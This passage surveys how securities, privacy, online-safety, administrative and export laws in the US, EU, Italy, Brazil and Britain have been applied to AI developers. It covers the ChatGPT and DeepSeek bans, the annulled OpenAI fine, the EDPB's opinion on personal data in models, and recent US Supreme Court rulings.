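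### When the warning is accurate

Anthropic's prospectus is good evidence that disclosure law can bring out facts about frontier models. It describes the four break-ins, the training delay and a recent FTC demand for information in one public document, which carries heavy liability for misstatements. Listed companies must also keep reporting. Under a 2023 SEC rule, they must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The theft of a frontier model could well qualify. A model breaking into another company's systems might not, because the rule covers the security of the listed company's own systems and data. A developer that stays private files neither a prospectus nor these later reports with the SEC.

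A company that has accurately described a danger has largely done what securities law requires. The description also protects the company, because a shareholder who bought after reading about the risk can't easily claim to have been misled. The same description may help people suing under other laws, and Anthropic warned investors that its statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation." But the SEC can't order a developer to test a model for longer, keep it off the internet or stop using it in-house just because the company called it dangerous in its prospectus.

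Anthropic, for example, told investors that insurers might not have enough money to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That risk gives shareholders a reason to pay less for the stock. It also means that compensation for victims could run out, but securities law doesn't require Anthropic to set money aside or take extra care. If such an incident happened and the prospectus turned out to be false, Section 11 would compensate only the shareholders.

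Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement," covering the harms to everyone else. He sees a possible basis for it in Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, already requires these companies to report on how they have served those people. But it requires them to send the report only to shareholders, and it lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue to enforce the balancing duty.

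## What have regulators outside the United States done?

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority issued an order that led the company to take it offline in Italy. The authority, known as the Garante, had no AI law to apply. It relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's 2016 privacy law, because OpenAI had trained its models on information about people. The SEC, by contrast, can't make a developer withdraw a model that the developer has honestly described as dangerous.

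### The hooks in European privacy law

The GDPR, which took effect in 2018, covers companies based in the EU and foreign companies that offer services to people there. It applies to "personal data," meaning any information about an identifiable person, and to almost anything a company does with that data, including copying it from public websites. A developer that collects text from the web therefore owes duties to millions of people who may never use its product. Most of the US laws described so far protect a customer, borrower, job applicant or investor, so they are hard to apply to a model that nobody has bought yet.

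A company needs one of six legal bases to use personal data. Developers can't ask everyone on the web for consent, so they usually rely on "legitimate interests." To do so, a developer must have a lawful and genuine purpose, need the data to achieve it, and show that people's rights don't outweigh it.

Personal data must also be accurate, which is hard to guarantee when a chatbot makes things up. In 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his children. OpenAI could stop ChatGPT from discussing him, but a developer can't find and edit a false statement in a model the way it can in a database.

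The regulation also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, another law allows them, or the person explicitly agrees. In most cases the person can demand that a human review the decision. France had already restricted automated decisions in 1978.

Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, even for a first violation. They can also order it to stop using the data, and they don't have to go to court first.

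### Italy's block and the fine that failed

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats and, in some cases, their payment details. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data, told people too little about how it used their data, gave inaccurate answers about them, and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy.

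In April the Garante offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI made certain changes, and ChatGPT returned on April 28. OpenAI published more about its training data, asked users to confirm their age, and addressed people's right to refuse the use of their data for training, according to ThePrint. The Garante compromised on accuracy by agreeing that OpenAI could delete false information about a person if it could not technically correct it. A stricter reading of the law might have kept ChatGPT out of Italy indefinitely.

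The penalty came much later, in December 2024, when the Garante announced a €15 million fine, partly because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Garante also accused OpenAI of failing to notify it of the March 2023 breach, check users' ages, and run a public information campaign it had required that year. OpenAI complained that the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period. But the legal limit depends on worldwide revenue, and the Garante said it had taken OpenAI's cooperation into account.

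OpenAI got the fine annulled without having to show that it had obeyed the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop," a company with a base in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator on cross-border matters. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian ban, and Ireland's regulator formally recognized it on February 15, 2024. The Garante had opened its penalty case 20 days earlier but didn't decide it until November.

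The Garante sent Ireland the part of the case about continuing violations and kept the part about violations it considered complete before the Irish regulator took over. In March 2026 a Rome court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), held that the Garante should have sent everything. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless the first one has already made a final decision. The judge added that the Garante's distinction would force a court to examine the violations before it could decide who had authority over them.

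The judge therefore never considered whether OpenAI had a legal basis for its training. Ireland can still examine that question, and national regulators can still take urgent temporary measures, including another block like the one in 2023. But the ruling gives a company under investigation a good reason to open an office in a country whose regulator it prefers. PPC Land argues that the one-stop shop has concentrated power in a single country in this way.

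The Garante has been freer to act against companies that have no base in the EU. In February 2023, eight weeks before it acted against ChatGPT, it blocked the companion chatbot Replika, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In April 2025 it fined Replika's American maker, Luka, €5 million for lacking a legal basis and adequate age checks. In July 2026 it fined Character.AI's operator €158,000, partly over weak protections for minors and a late risk assessment, according to Borsa Italiana (2026).

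On January 28, 2025, about a week after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data it collected. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On January 30, the Garante banned it from processing Italians' data. The ban covered DeepSeek's own service, but the company had also published R1's weights, and the ban didn't affect copies that people had downloaded to their own computers.

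Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summed up the European record after the Rome ruling as "One Fine, Zero Survivors." That count seems to leave out the Replika fine and predates the one against Character.AI, but it fairly describes how the largest developers have done.

### Does a model contain personal data?

Regulators disagreed about whether the numbers that make up an AI model count as personal data. Hamburg's regulator argued in July 2024 that large language models don't store personal data, because they hold only statistical relationships between fragments of words. If that is right, the GDPR would cover the training and a chatbot's answers but not the model itself. Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board to settle the question.

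In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded that whether an AI model trained on personal data is anonymous depends on the model. The board reasoned that a model can "absorb" information about people during training and that others can sometimes extract it. It would treat a model as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, and very unlikely that the model would reveal such data in response to a question, even by accident. The board would consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

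This test is demanding because the risk has to be insignificant for every person in the training data, not just on average. Regulators should also consider what someone with direct access to the model could extract, so a filter on a chatbot's answers may not be enough. A model trained to imitate a particular person's voice fails automatically, and a frontier model that can recite the biographies of thousands of public figures would probably have trouble passing too.

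The answer matters most when a developer has trained a model unlawfully. The board described three situations:

- **The model contains personal data and its developer uses it.** The regulator decides case by case whether the unlawful training makes later use unlawful as well.
- **The model contains personal data and another company uses it.** That company should have checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a violation. The riskier the use, the more thorough the check should be.
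- **The developer has made the model anonymous.** The GDPR no longer applies to running the model, so the unlawful training doesn't affect its later use. The regulator can still punish the training.

The FTC's order against Everalbum handled the third situation in nearly the opposite way. It covered any model that the company had developed with the forbidden data, even if the model no longer contained any of that data. The European approach gives developers a reason to remove personal data from their models, and machine unlearning might help with that. But the European approach also lets a developer keep much of what it gained by breaking the law, unless the regulator imposes a large enough fine or orders deletion because the training itself was unlawful.

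The board said regulators could order a developer to delete a whole model, but only if deleting part of the training data isn't possible and the order is proportionate. Regulators may consider how serious the violation was, how much data it involved, how much deletion would cost, and whether the developer could retrain the model instead. A frontier developer would have a strong argument that deletion would cost too much.

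The board's newer opinion is guidance, so a court could reject it. But the Rome judge called the board's 2019 opinion an authoritative guide to interpretation and annulled a €15 million fine largely because of it. Developers and regulators therefore both have good reason to take the newer opinion seriously.

### When a credit score is a decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has issued the clearest rulings on how the GDPR applies to algorithms. They concern credit scoring, and national courts must follow them.

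SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. An applicant rejected by a lender asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because a loan applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation it didn't have, while the credit agency, which had one, would have no duty to provide it.

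The US judge in the Workday case reasoned similarly when she refused to let employers delegate hiring to a vendor that applicants couldn't sue, but she was deciding only whether one lawsuit could proceed. The SCHUFA ruling applies to scoring companies across the EU and could extend to firms that score job applicants or tenants.

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the details were trade secrets, it had to give them to a regulator or court, which would decide what the customer could see.

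The court suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. That would solve a problem with the US notices described earlier, which can list an applicant's late payments and high card balances without indicating whether fixing either one would have been enough to change the decision.

These rights are weaker than they look because a lender can treat the score as one factor among several, or have an employee review each case, and then argue that no computer decided alone. A regulator has to find out whether the employee ever disagrees with the score. The rights also help only one person at a time, and using them doesn't reveal whether a model disadvantages a whole group. Europe's separate discrimination laws cover that problem.

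### Brazil halts Meta's training

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, moved even faster than Italy's. On June 26, 2024, Meta adopted a privacy policy that let it train generative AI on Brazilians' public posts. On July 2, the ANPD ordered Meta to stop or pay 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. The agency doubted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, and said Meta had told users too little, made it too hard for them to object, and failed to protect children's data.

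The fine was tiny for a company of Meta's size, but Meta complied and suspended some of its AI tools in Brazil. The ANPD lifted the ban on August 30, which allowed Meta to train on most of the same posts as before. Meta had agreed to notify users, offer a simpler way to object (including for people without accounts), and exclude data from minors' accounts.

In May 2025 an appeals court in Cologne refused a consumer group's urgent request to stop Meta from training on Europeans' public posts. After a quick review, the court found that legitimate interests could justify the training, partly because users could object. Privacy law can delay training and give people a better chance to opt out, but regulators and courts have generally not used it to forbid training on public data altogether.

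### Britain relies on existing regulators

Britain made the use of existing law a deliberate policy. In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper that rejected a general AI law and a new AI regulator. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
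- ways for people to contest decisions and get redress

The principles had no legal force. Ministers argued that a regulator that knows banking or medicine can judge the risks of AI in that field better than a general AI authority could, and that a detailed statute would soon be out of date.

In February 2024 the UK government asked key regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. The Financial Conduct Authority pointed to its existing rules on how firms treat customers and on the personal responsibility of senior managers. The medicines regulator planned stricter classification for some AI medical devices. The equality regulator warned that its budget limited what it could do. Each plan covered the regulator's own field, and none of the regulators was responsible for the safety of general-purpose models as such.

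The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, had predicted much of this in July 2023. It found that large parts of the economy, including recruitment and parts of the public sector such as policing, had no regulator with full authority to apply the principles. A legal analysis it commissioned found that people would often struggle to get redress even when the law was on their side, partly because they might not know that anyone had used AI on them. The institute recommended a legal duty on regulators to consider the principles. This would help regulators that were willing to act, but it wouldn't create a regulator for fields that lacked one.

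Where a regulator did have authority, the approach could work reasonably well. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces Britain's version of the GDPR, threatened to stop Snap from offering its chatbot My AI because Snap hadn't properly assessed the risks to children's privacy. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024.

### What the Grok case exposed

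In January 2026, users of the social network X were using its chatbot account, Grok, to make sexual images of real people, including children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened an investigation on January 12. According to Ofcom, X had said by January 15 that it had restricted Grok.

Ofcom was using the Online Safety Act, a recent law. Parliament passed it in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT appeared, and its main duties took effect in 2025. Even so, it fits chatbots badly because it mostly regulates services where people share content with each other or search the web. In a February update, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that talks to only one user at a time, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography.

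The rules therefore depended on where a person made an illegal image. If the Grok account on X made it and users shared it there, X had to assess the risk and take the image down quickly. Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the creation of images in the separate Grok app, which is run by X's sister company xAI. It could look only at whether xAI had checked users' ages before showing them pornography.

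The older privacy law had no such gap. In February, the ICO opened its own investigation into how both X and xAI had developed and deployed Grok. Grok had altered pictures of real people, and a picture of an identifiable person is personal data wherever the software runs.

Ofcom's case has moved slowly. Its researchers planned to test X and Grok with their own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and its handling of complaints. By then it had found that people using some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age. X fixed this problem, which had little to do with Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) showed no provisional finding against X nine months after the case began.

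If Ofcom finds a violation, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to block the site. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Ofcom's head of online safety conceded that this process isn't especially quick (Griffiths, 2026). He suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order a company to take interim action in urgent cases. The Garante had that power in 2023 and used it within ten days.

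### The AI bill that hasn't arrived

Before winning the July 2024 election, the UK Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful AI models, and the new government repeated the promise that month. More than two years later, no such law exists. In September 2026 a government spokesperson said that nobody should assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient," according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

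In November, a parliamentary committee went further and recommended new legislation as well as better use of existing laws. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) noted that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. The institute can't insist on seeing a model before release or act if it disagrees with a company about safety.

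On December 6, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that he also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. He feared that developers would withhold their best models from Britain. Officials also worried that a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American models. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

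OpenAI withdrew services in Italy, and Meta in Brazil, after regulators acted, so the fear that regulation will lead AI companies to withdraw has a basis. Both companies returned within weeks or months, once they had agreed to the regulators' terms. But those terms were easy to meet, mostly notices and ways to object. A developer might react differently to a law that could delay a frontier model for months, especially in a market smaller than the EU.

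In October the British government proposed adding a clause to a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). The clause would be a clear departure from relying on regulators' existing powers, though it wouldn't require every developer to have its models tested before release.

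### Speed, remedies and appeals

| Action | Law | First binding order | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy blocks ChatGPT (2023) | GDPR (2016) | 10 days after the data breach | Service returned in four weeks, with changes |
| Italy fines OpenAI (2024) | GDPR (2016) | 19 months after the block | Court annulled the fine in 2026 |
| Brazil halts Meta's training (2024) | General Data Protection Law (2018) | 6 days after the new policy | Ban lifted in two months, with changes |
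| Italy blocks DeepSeek (2025) | GDPR (2016) | 2 days after the first questions | People could still run downloaded copies of R1 |
| Britain investigates X over Grok (2026) | Online Safety Act (2023) | None by mid-October 2026 | Investigation continues |

The fast actions were all temporary bans that a regulator could impose on its own. When regulators had to prove a violation and justify a penalty, they were about as slow as the FTC, which settled with Rite Aid more than three years after the company stopped using facial recognition. US agencies can also be quick when they only have to interpret a law, as the FCC was when it ruled on AI voices twelve days after the fake Biden calls.

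The foreign regulators' laws are also much younger than Section 5. Europe and Brazil wrote their privacy laws with internet companies in mind, which helps explain the bans and the fines based on worldwide revenue. The EU has kept adding laws. In August 2026, the European Commission put ChatGPT under the stricter tier of the Digital Services Act of 2022, according to Adnkronos' *ChatGPT, Reddit e Roblox nel mirino dell'antitrust UE* (2026). The EU also passed the AI Act to make developers of the most capable models assess large-scale dangers, which privacy law doesn't require.

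The FTC has made companies delete models in several settlements, a strong remedy that European regulators have used less often. South Korea's order against Alipay is a rare foreign equivalent. European regulators have more power to fine companies, because the FTC usually can't penalize a first violation of Section 5.

Foreign penalties seem to survive appeal less often than American settlements, but the comparison is unfair. The FTC's theories mostly survive because companies settle before a court can test them, whereas European regulators impose fines without the company's agreement, and large companies challenge them in court. Within days of the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million privacy fine against Amazon, even though it agreed that Amazon had broken the law, according to PPC Land.

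Regulators have also won some of these cases. A British tribunal threw out the ICO's case against Clearview AI in 2023, ruling that the ICO had no authority over the company, but a higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back. In September 2026, Italy's top court made it harder for companies to escape privacy fines on the grounds that the Garante had missed a deadline, according to Zazoom's *Privacy la Cassazione rafforza i poteri del Garante* (2026). That ruling wouldn't have saved the OpenAI fine, which failed because the wrong country's regulator had imposed it.

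## Do these readings of the law last?

A court may reject an agency's reading of an old law, or a new administration may drop the reading even if it is right. A court annulled Italy's fine against OpenAI, but in the United States a change of president has undone far more AI regulation than any judge has. A weak reading can also last for years if every company settles, because no court then rules on it.

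### Who decides what a statute means

Under a 1984 precedent called *Chevron*, judges had to accept any permissible reading of an ambiguous statute by the agency in charge of it, even if they would have read it differently. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now have to decide for themselves what a statute means.

Judges can still give weight to an agency's view if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent. They have traditionally respected a reading most when the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the law and then kept to it. Most readings about AI came decades after the statute, so they lack that advantage, as do the reversals. The CFPB gets no deference for its new view that the credit law has no effects test, which reversed a position that federal regulators had held since the 1970s.

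An agency's reading is more likely to last where Congress expressly gave the agency discretion, because a court checks only that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. The FTC Act, for instance, lets the FTC make rules that "define with specificity" which practices are unfair. A formal rule about an AI practice would probably fare better in court than a blog post saying that the Act already covers it, though the rule would take much longer to make.

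In June 2025 the Supreme Court extended this independence to trial judges in lawsuits about matters an agency had already ruled on. Companies have 60 days to challenge certain agency orders, including many of the FCC's, in an appeals court. Some courts had concluded that trial judges must follow an order after that deadline. The justices rejected that view 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, and held that a trial judge must interpret the statute independently while giving the agency's view appropriate respect.

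A judge who disagrees with the FCC's ruling on AI voices can decline to apply it in that case, but the ruling itself stands. A company that calls people with a cloned voice could therefore win in one court and lose in another until a higher court settles the question. Healthcare companies already face this problem with text messages. The FCC had required different kinds of consent for informational and marketing texts, but individual courts will now decide what consent each type of text needs, as Razmazma and Ratican explain in *Supreme Court's McLaughlin Decision Creates New Uncertainty for Healthcare Text Message Compliance*.

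### Large powers in old statutes

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance has to show "clear congressional authorization," not just a broad or vague phrase in a statute. The Supreme Court formally adopted the doctrine in 2022, in a case about power plants. Several justices applied it in February 2026 to President Trump's tariffs, which he had based on a 1977 emergency law that lets the president "regulate" imports. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine justices held that the law doesn't authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts found it telling that no president had used it for tariffs before.

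Only two other justices joined the part of his opinion that relied on the doctrine. Three more reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation suggests that most of the Court now prefers a milder version of the doctrine, in which judges consider what a reasonable reader would think Congress had meant.

Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) advises people who challenge the government to show that the power it claims is new, particularly if an agency has suddenly found it in decades-old text. That describes much AI regulation, but most of the cases so far are too small for the major questions doctrine to matter. For example, the FTC doesn't need special permission from Congress to stop a company from lying about its AI detector.

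The doctrine would be a serious obstacle if the FTC declared it "unfair" to release a frontier model without the agency's approval. The FTC would be claiming control over a huge industry based on one word it has never used that way. A crisis might not remove this obstacle, since Roberts and the two justices who joined him refused to make an exception for emergency laws.

### Penalties and juries

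The Supreme Court has also limited how agencies impose fines. In June 2024 it held 6–3 that a defendant has a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud (SCOTUSblog, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy*). The SEC therefore has to seek those penalties in federal court rather than before its in-house judges. The decision may not cover in-house cases that seek other remedies, such as an order to stop the conduct (the law firm Proskauer, *Supreme Court Bars SEC Administrative Proceedings for Civil Penalties*).

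Two years later, the Court ruled 8–1 that the FCC could keep its own system of fines, because a company can insist on a jury trial before it has to pay. The case concerned more than $100 million in fines against AT&T and Verizon over customers' location data, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026).

A company accused of AI washing can still settle with the SEC without a jury. If it refuses, the SEC has to persuade jurors that the company's claims about its model were false, which may make the agency less willing to bring borderline cases. *Jarkesy* affects the FTC less, because the FTC's in-house orders mostly tell companies to do something or stop doing it, and it already has to go to court to collect penalties. Since *AMG Capital* took away its main way to obtain refunds, the FTC has depended even more on what those orders can require.

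### Why "make it safe" is hard to enforce

The billing manager at LabMD, a medical laboratory, had a file-sharing program on her work computer that exposed a file of patients' personal information. The FTC ordered LabMD to run a security program "reasonably designed" to protect such information. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, assumed that LabMD's carelessness was unfair but threw out the order because it didn't tell the company to do or stop doing anything specific.

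The judges imagined what would happen if the FTC tried to enforce it:

1. The FTC tells a trial judge that LabMD has violated the order because its program lacks a certain safeguard, x.
2. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program doesn't need x. The FTC's expert, who is equally qualified, says it does.
3. The order doesn't mention x, so the judge has no way to choose between them. The FTC can't prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, as it must.
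4. If the judge orders LabMD to add x anyway, that changes the order at a hearing about whether LabMD broke it. The FTC could then come back for y and z, and the judge would end up helping to manage the company.

Large penalties make the vagueness a more serious problem. A company that breaks one requirement for a year could owe over $19 million at the current maximum of $53,088 a day for a continuing violation. The court said that punishing a company under an order too vague to understand would violate its right to due process.

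An order to make an AI model safe would have the same problem. Suppose the FTC ordered a developer to take "reasonable measures" to stop its model from helping hackers. The developer filters users' requests and has its own staff test the model for a week, but the FTC's expert says it should have hired outside testers for a month. A judge who followed *LabMD* would probably rule for the developer. Data security at least had some widely accepted practices by 2018, whereas experts on frontier models still disagree about what many safety tests prove.

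The FTC could write a more specific order that requires the developer to run a named test before each release, hold back any model that scores above a stated level, and show the results to an outside inspector. The court suggested that a narrow order, such as one to prevent employees from installing unauthorized programs, would have been fine in LabMD's case. But FTC orders usually last twenty years, and an AI test can become useless in one or two. The FTC could seek to update the order, but the developer could contest each change.

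The court also said that an unfair practice must both cause substantial injury and violate a well-established policy found in the Constitution, a statute or the common law (the law judges develop through their decisions). In LabMD's case, the court took the source of that policy to be the law of negligence. An agency that wanted to call a careless model release unfair would probably have to rely on negligence law too.

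*LabMD* is binding only in the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. But a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so a national AI company could choose the Eleventh. Boshell writes in *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"* that the decision also calls into question whether the FTC can enforce its existing consent orders, since its cybersecurity orders rely on similarly flexible standards.

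### What a new administration can undo

Agencies usually withdraw guidance first because they can do it overnight. The EEOC took down its AI documents the month President Trump returned to office. Rules last longer because they are slow to repeal. The CFPB took eight months to end the effects test and still faces two lawsuits over the change.

Settlements tend to last longer still, mainly because the agency has to reopen each one separately and frees only one company by doing so. That company may already have paid or deleted whatever the settlement required. But a settlement has little legal protection if the company wants to be released. Two commissioners ended Rytr's 20-year order with a single vote, four months before the CFPB finished its rule.

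Statutes and court judgments outlast an administration, but agencies can stop enforcing a law, as the EEOC has largely done with disparate impact.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress designed the FTC to change direction slowly. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and by law the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

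In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes rules, decides cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to remove the people who run it. On the same day, the Court upheld limits on the president's power to remove Federal Reserve governors. The president can probably now remove members of dozens of other commissions without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

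The ruling lets a new president change the FTC's position on AI much faster. If Slaughter and Bedoya had still been in office in December 2025 and had voted to keep the Rytr order, the vote would have tied 2–2 and the order would presumably have stayed in place. The next president will be able to remove all the current commissioners just as easily.

The decision changes less at the CFPB, FDA and NHTSA, whose heads the president could already fire. Even the FTC was hardly acting independently before the ruling. In April 2026 it told senators that it had often been "the tip of the spear" for the administration's priorities.

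Congress could still make existing orders harder to undo. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a supermajority vote, so that at least one commissioner from the minority party would have to agree. This requirement would also make it harder to issue new orders.

### What survived

By December 2026, these measures from 2020 to 2024 had fared as follows:

| Measure | Instrument | Legal basis | Status |
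|---|---|---|---|
| EEOC documents on hiring software (2022, 2023) | Guidance | Americans with Disabilities Act; Title VII | Removed from website, January 2025 |
| CFPB circulars on explaining credit denials (2022, 2023) | Guidance | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Withdrawn, May 2025 |
| CFPB circular on scores sold to employers (2024) | Guidance | Fair Credit Reporting Act | Withdrawn, May 2025 |
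| FDA recommendations on planned model updates (2024) | Guidance | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 515C | In use; revised in 2025 |
| SEC proposal on predictive technology (2023) | Proposed rule | Securities Exchange Act; Investment Advisers Act | Withdrawn, June 2025 |
| FTC ban on fake reviews, including AI-written ones (2024) | Rule | FTC Act | In force |
| FCC ruling on AI voices (2024) | Declaratory ruling | Telephone Consumer Protection Act | In force, but trial courts can disagree |
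| NHTSA crash reporting (2021) | General order | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act | In force; loosened in 2025 |
| FTC settlement with Everalbum (2021) | Consent order | Section 5 | Stands |
| FTC settlement with Rite Aid (2023) | Settlement | Section 5 | Stands |
| FTC settlement with Rytr (2024) | Consent order | Section 5 | Set aside, December 2025 |

Five of the six rules, rulings, orders and settlements survived, but only one of the five guidance documents and proposals did. These are prominent examples rather than a random sample, so the exact proportions mean little. Subject may matter as much as legal form. All the guidance that disappeared was about jobs or credit, where the administration opposed much of the earlier policy, and the guidance that survived was about medical devices.

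### Democratic control or unsettled law?

Supporters of the reversals can argue that elections are supposed to work this way. Agency officials had adopted these readings without a vote in Congress, and voters then chose a president who wanted lighter regulation. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which filed a brief supporting the president in *Slaughter*, argues in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* that officials are accountable only if the president can remove them.

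Critics answer that companies and the public need rules that last longer than one administration. A lender can be sued under ECOA for five years after a violation, which is longer than a presidential term. If it became careless about explaining its model's decisions when the CFPB withdrew its circulars in 2025, it could face a case in 2029 under a regulator that has reinstated them. Applicants also can't easily tell which of their rights anyone will enforce.

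The democratic argument is strongest for guidance, because a new official can fairly withdraw what a predecessor issued alone. It is weaker when an agency stops enforcing a provision Congress enacted. The EEOC's retreat from disparate impact, for example, put one president's policy ahead of a law that an earlier Congress and president had approved.

*Loper Bright* could eventually make the law more stable. The justices complained that *Chevron* had let agencies change course even when Congress had given them no power to do so. Once an appeals court decides what a statute means, a new administration can't simply adopt another reading in that circuit. But courts can decide these questions only if someone brings them a case, and most AI companies have preferred to settle.

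Congress can also settle a question itself. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove certain nonconsensual sexual images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a victim's request. The FTC has been able to enforce that requirement since May 2026. A future commission could fail to enforce the 48-hour deadline, but it couldn't withdraw it as the CFPB withdrew its circulars.

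## Which old powers have been used on frontier developers?

The federal government made two early attempts to apply older laws specifically to frontier models, and both ended within four months of the change of president in January 2025. One required developers to report large training runs, and the other would have controlled where they could send their most capable models. Neither required that a customer had been deceived or an applicant rejected, so both could cover a model that its developer used only in-house.

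### Reporting large training runs

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry toward military needs. The Act also lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." The Commerce Department had long used that power to survey defense suppliers. Willfully refusing to answer is a crime, with a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

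President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models." These are broadly capable models that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. A developer had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and how the model performed in tests where people tried to make it misbehave.

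Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. No publicly known model had used 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough internal connections. A cluster of that size would take about 12 days to reach the 10^26 threshold at full speed, or about 29 days at a more realistic 40% of full speed.

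In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the department had finished the rule.

Critics said Congress had meant the Act for shortages of military supplies, not for software safety. No court ruled on that objection. The government had a fairly good answer, because the Act's language on gathering information is broad and the armed forces have an obvious interest in what frontier models can do. Its case would have been much weaker if it had used the same language to block a model's release. A later president could restore the reporting duty with a new order, as long as Congress keeps renewing that part of the Act.

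### Controlling the export of weights

In the last week of Biden's term, the Commerce Department added model weights to the list of technologies that companies need a license to export. It relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers civilian technology with military uses. The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted transfers to most companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries.

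The rule didn't apply to models with published weights, or to models with unpublished weights that were weaker than the best published one. A developer could therefore have avoided the control by publishing its model's weights. Export law has traditionally exempted published information, partly because restricting it raises free speech problems. The rule also didn't stop foreign customers from using a model over the internet, since the weights would stay on the developer's servers.

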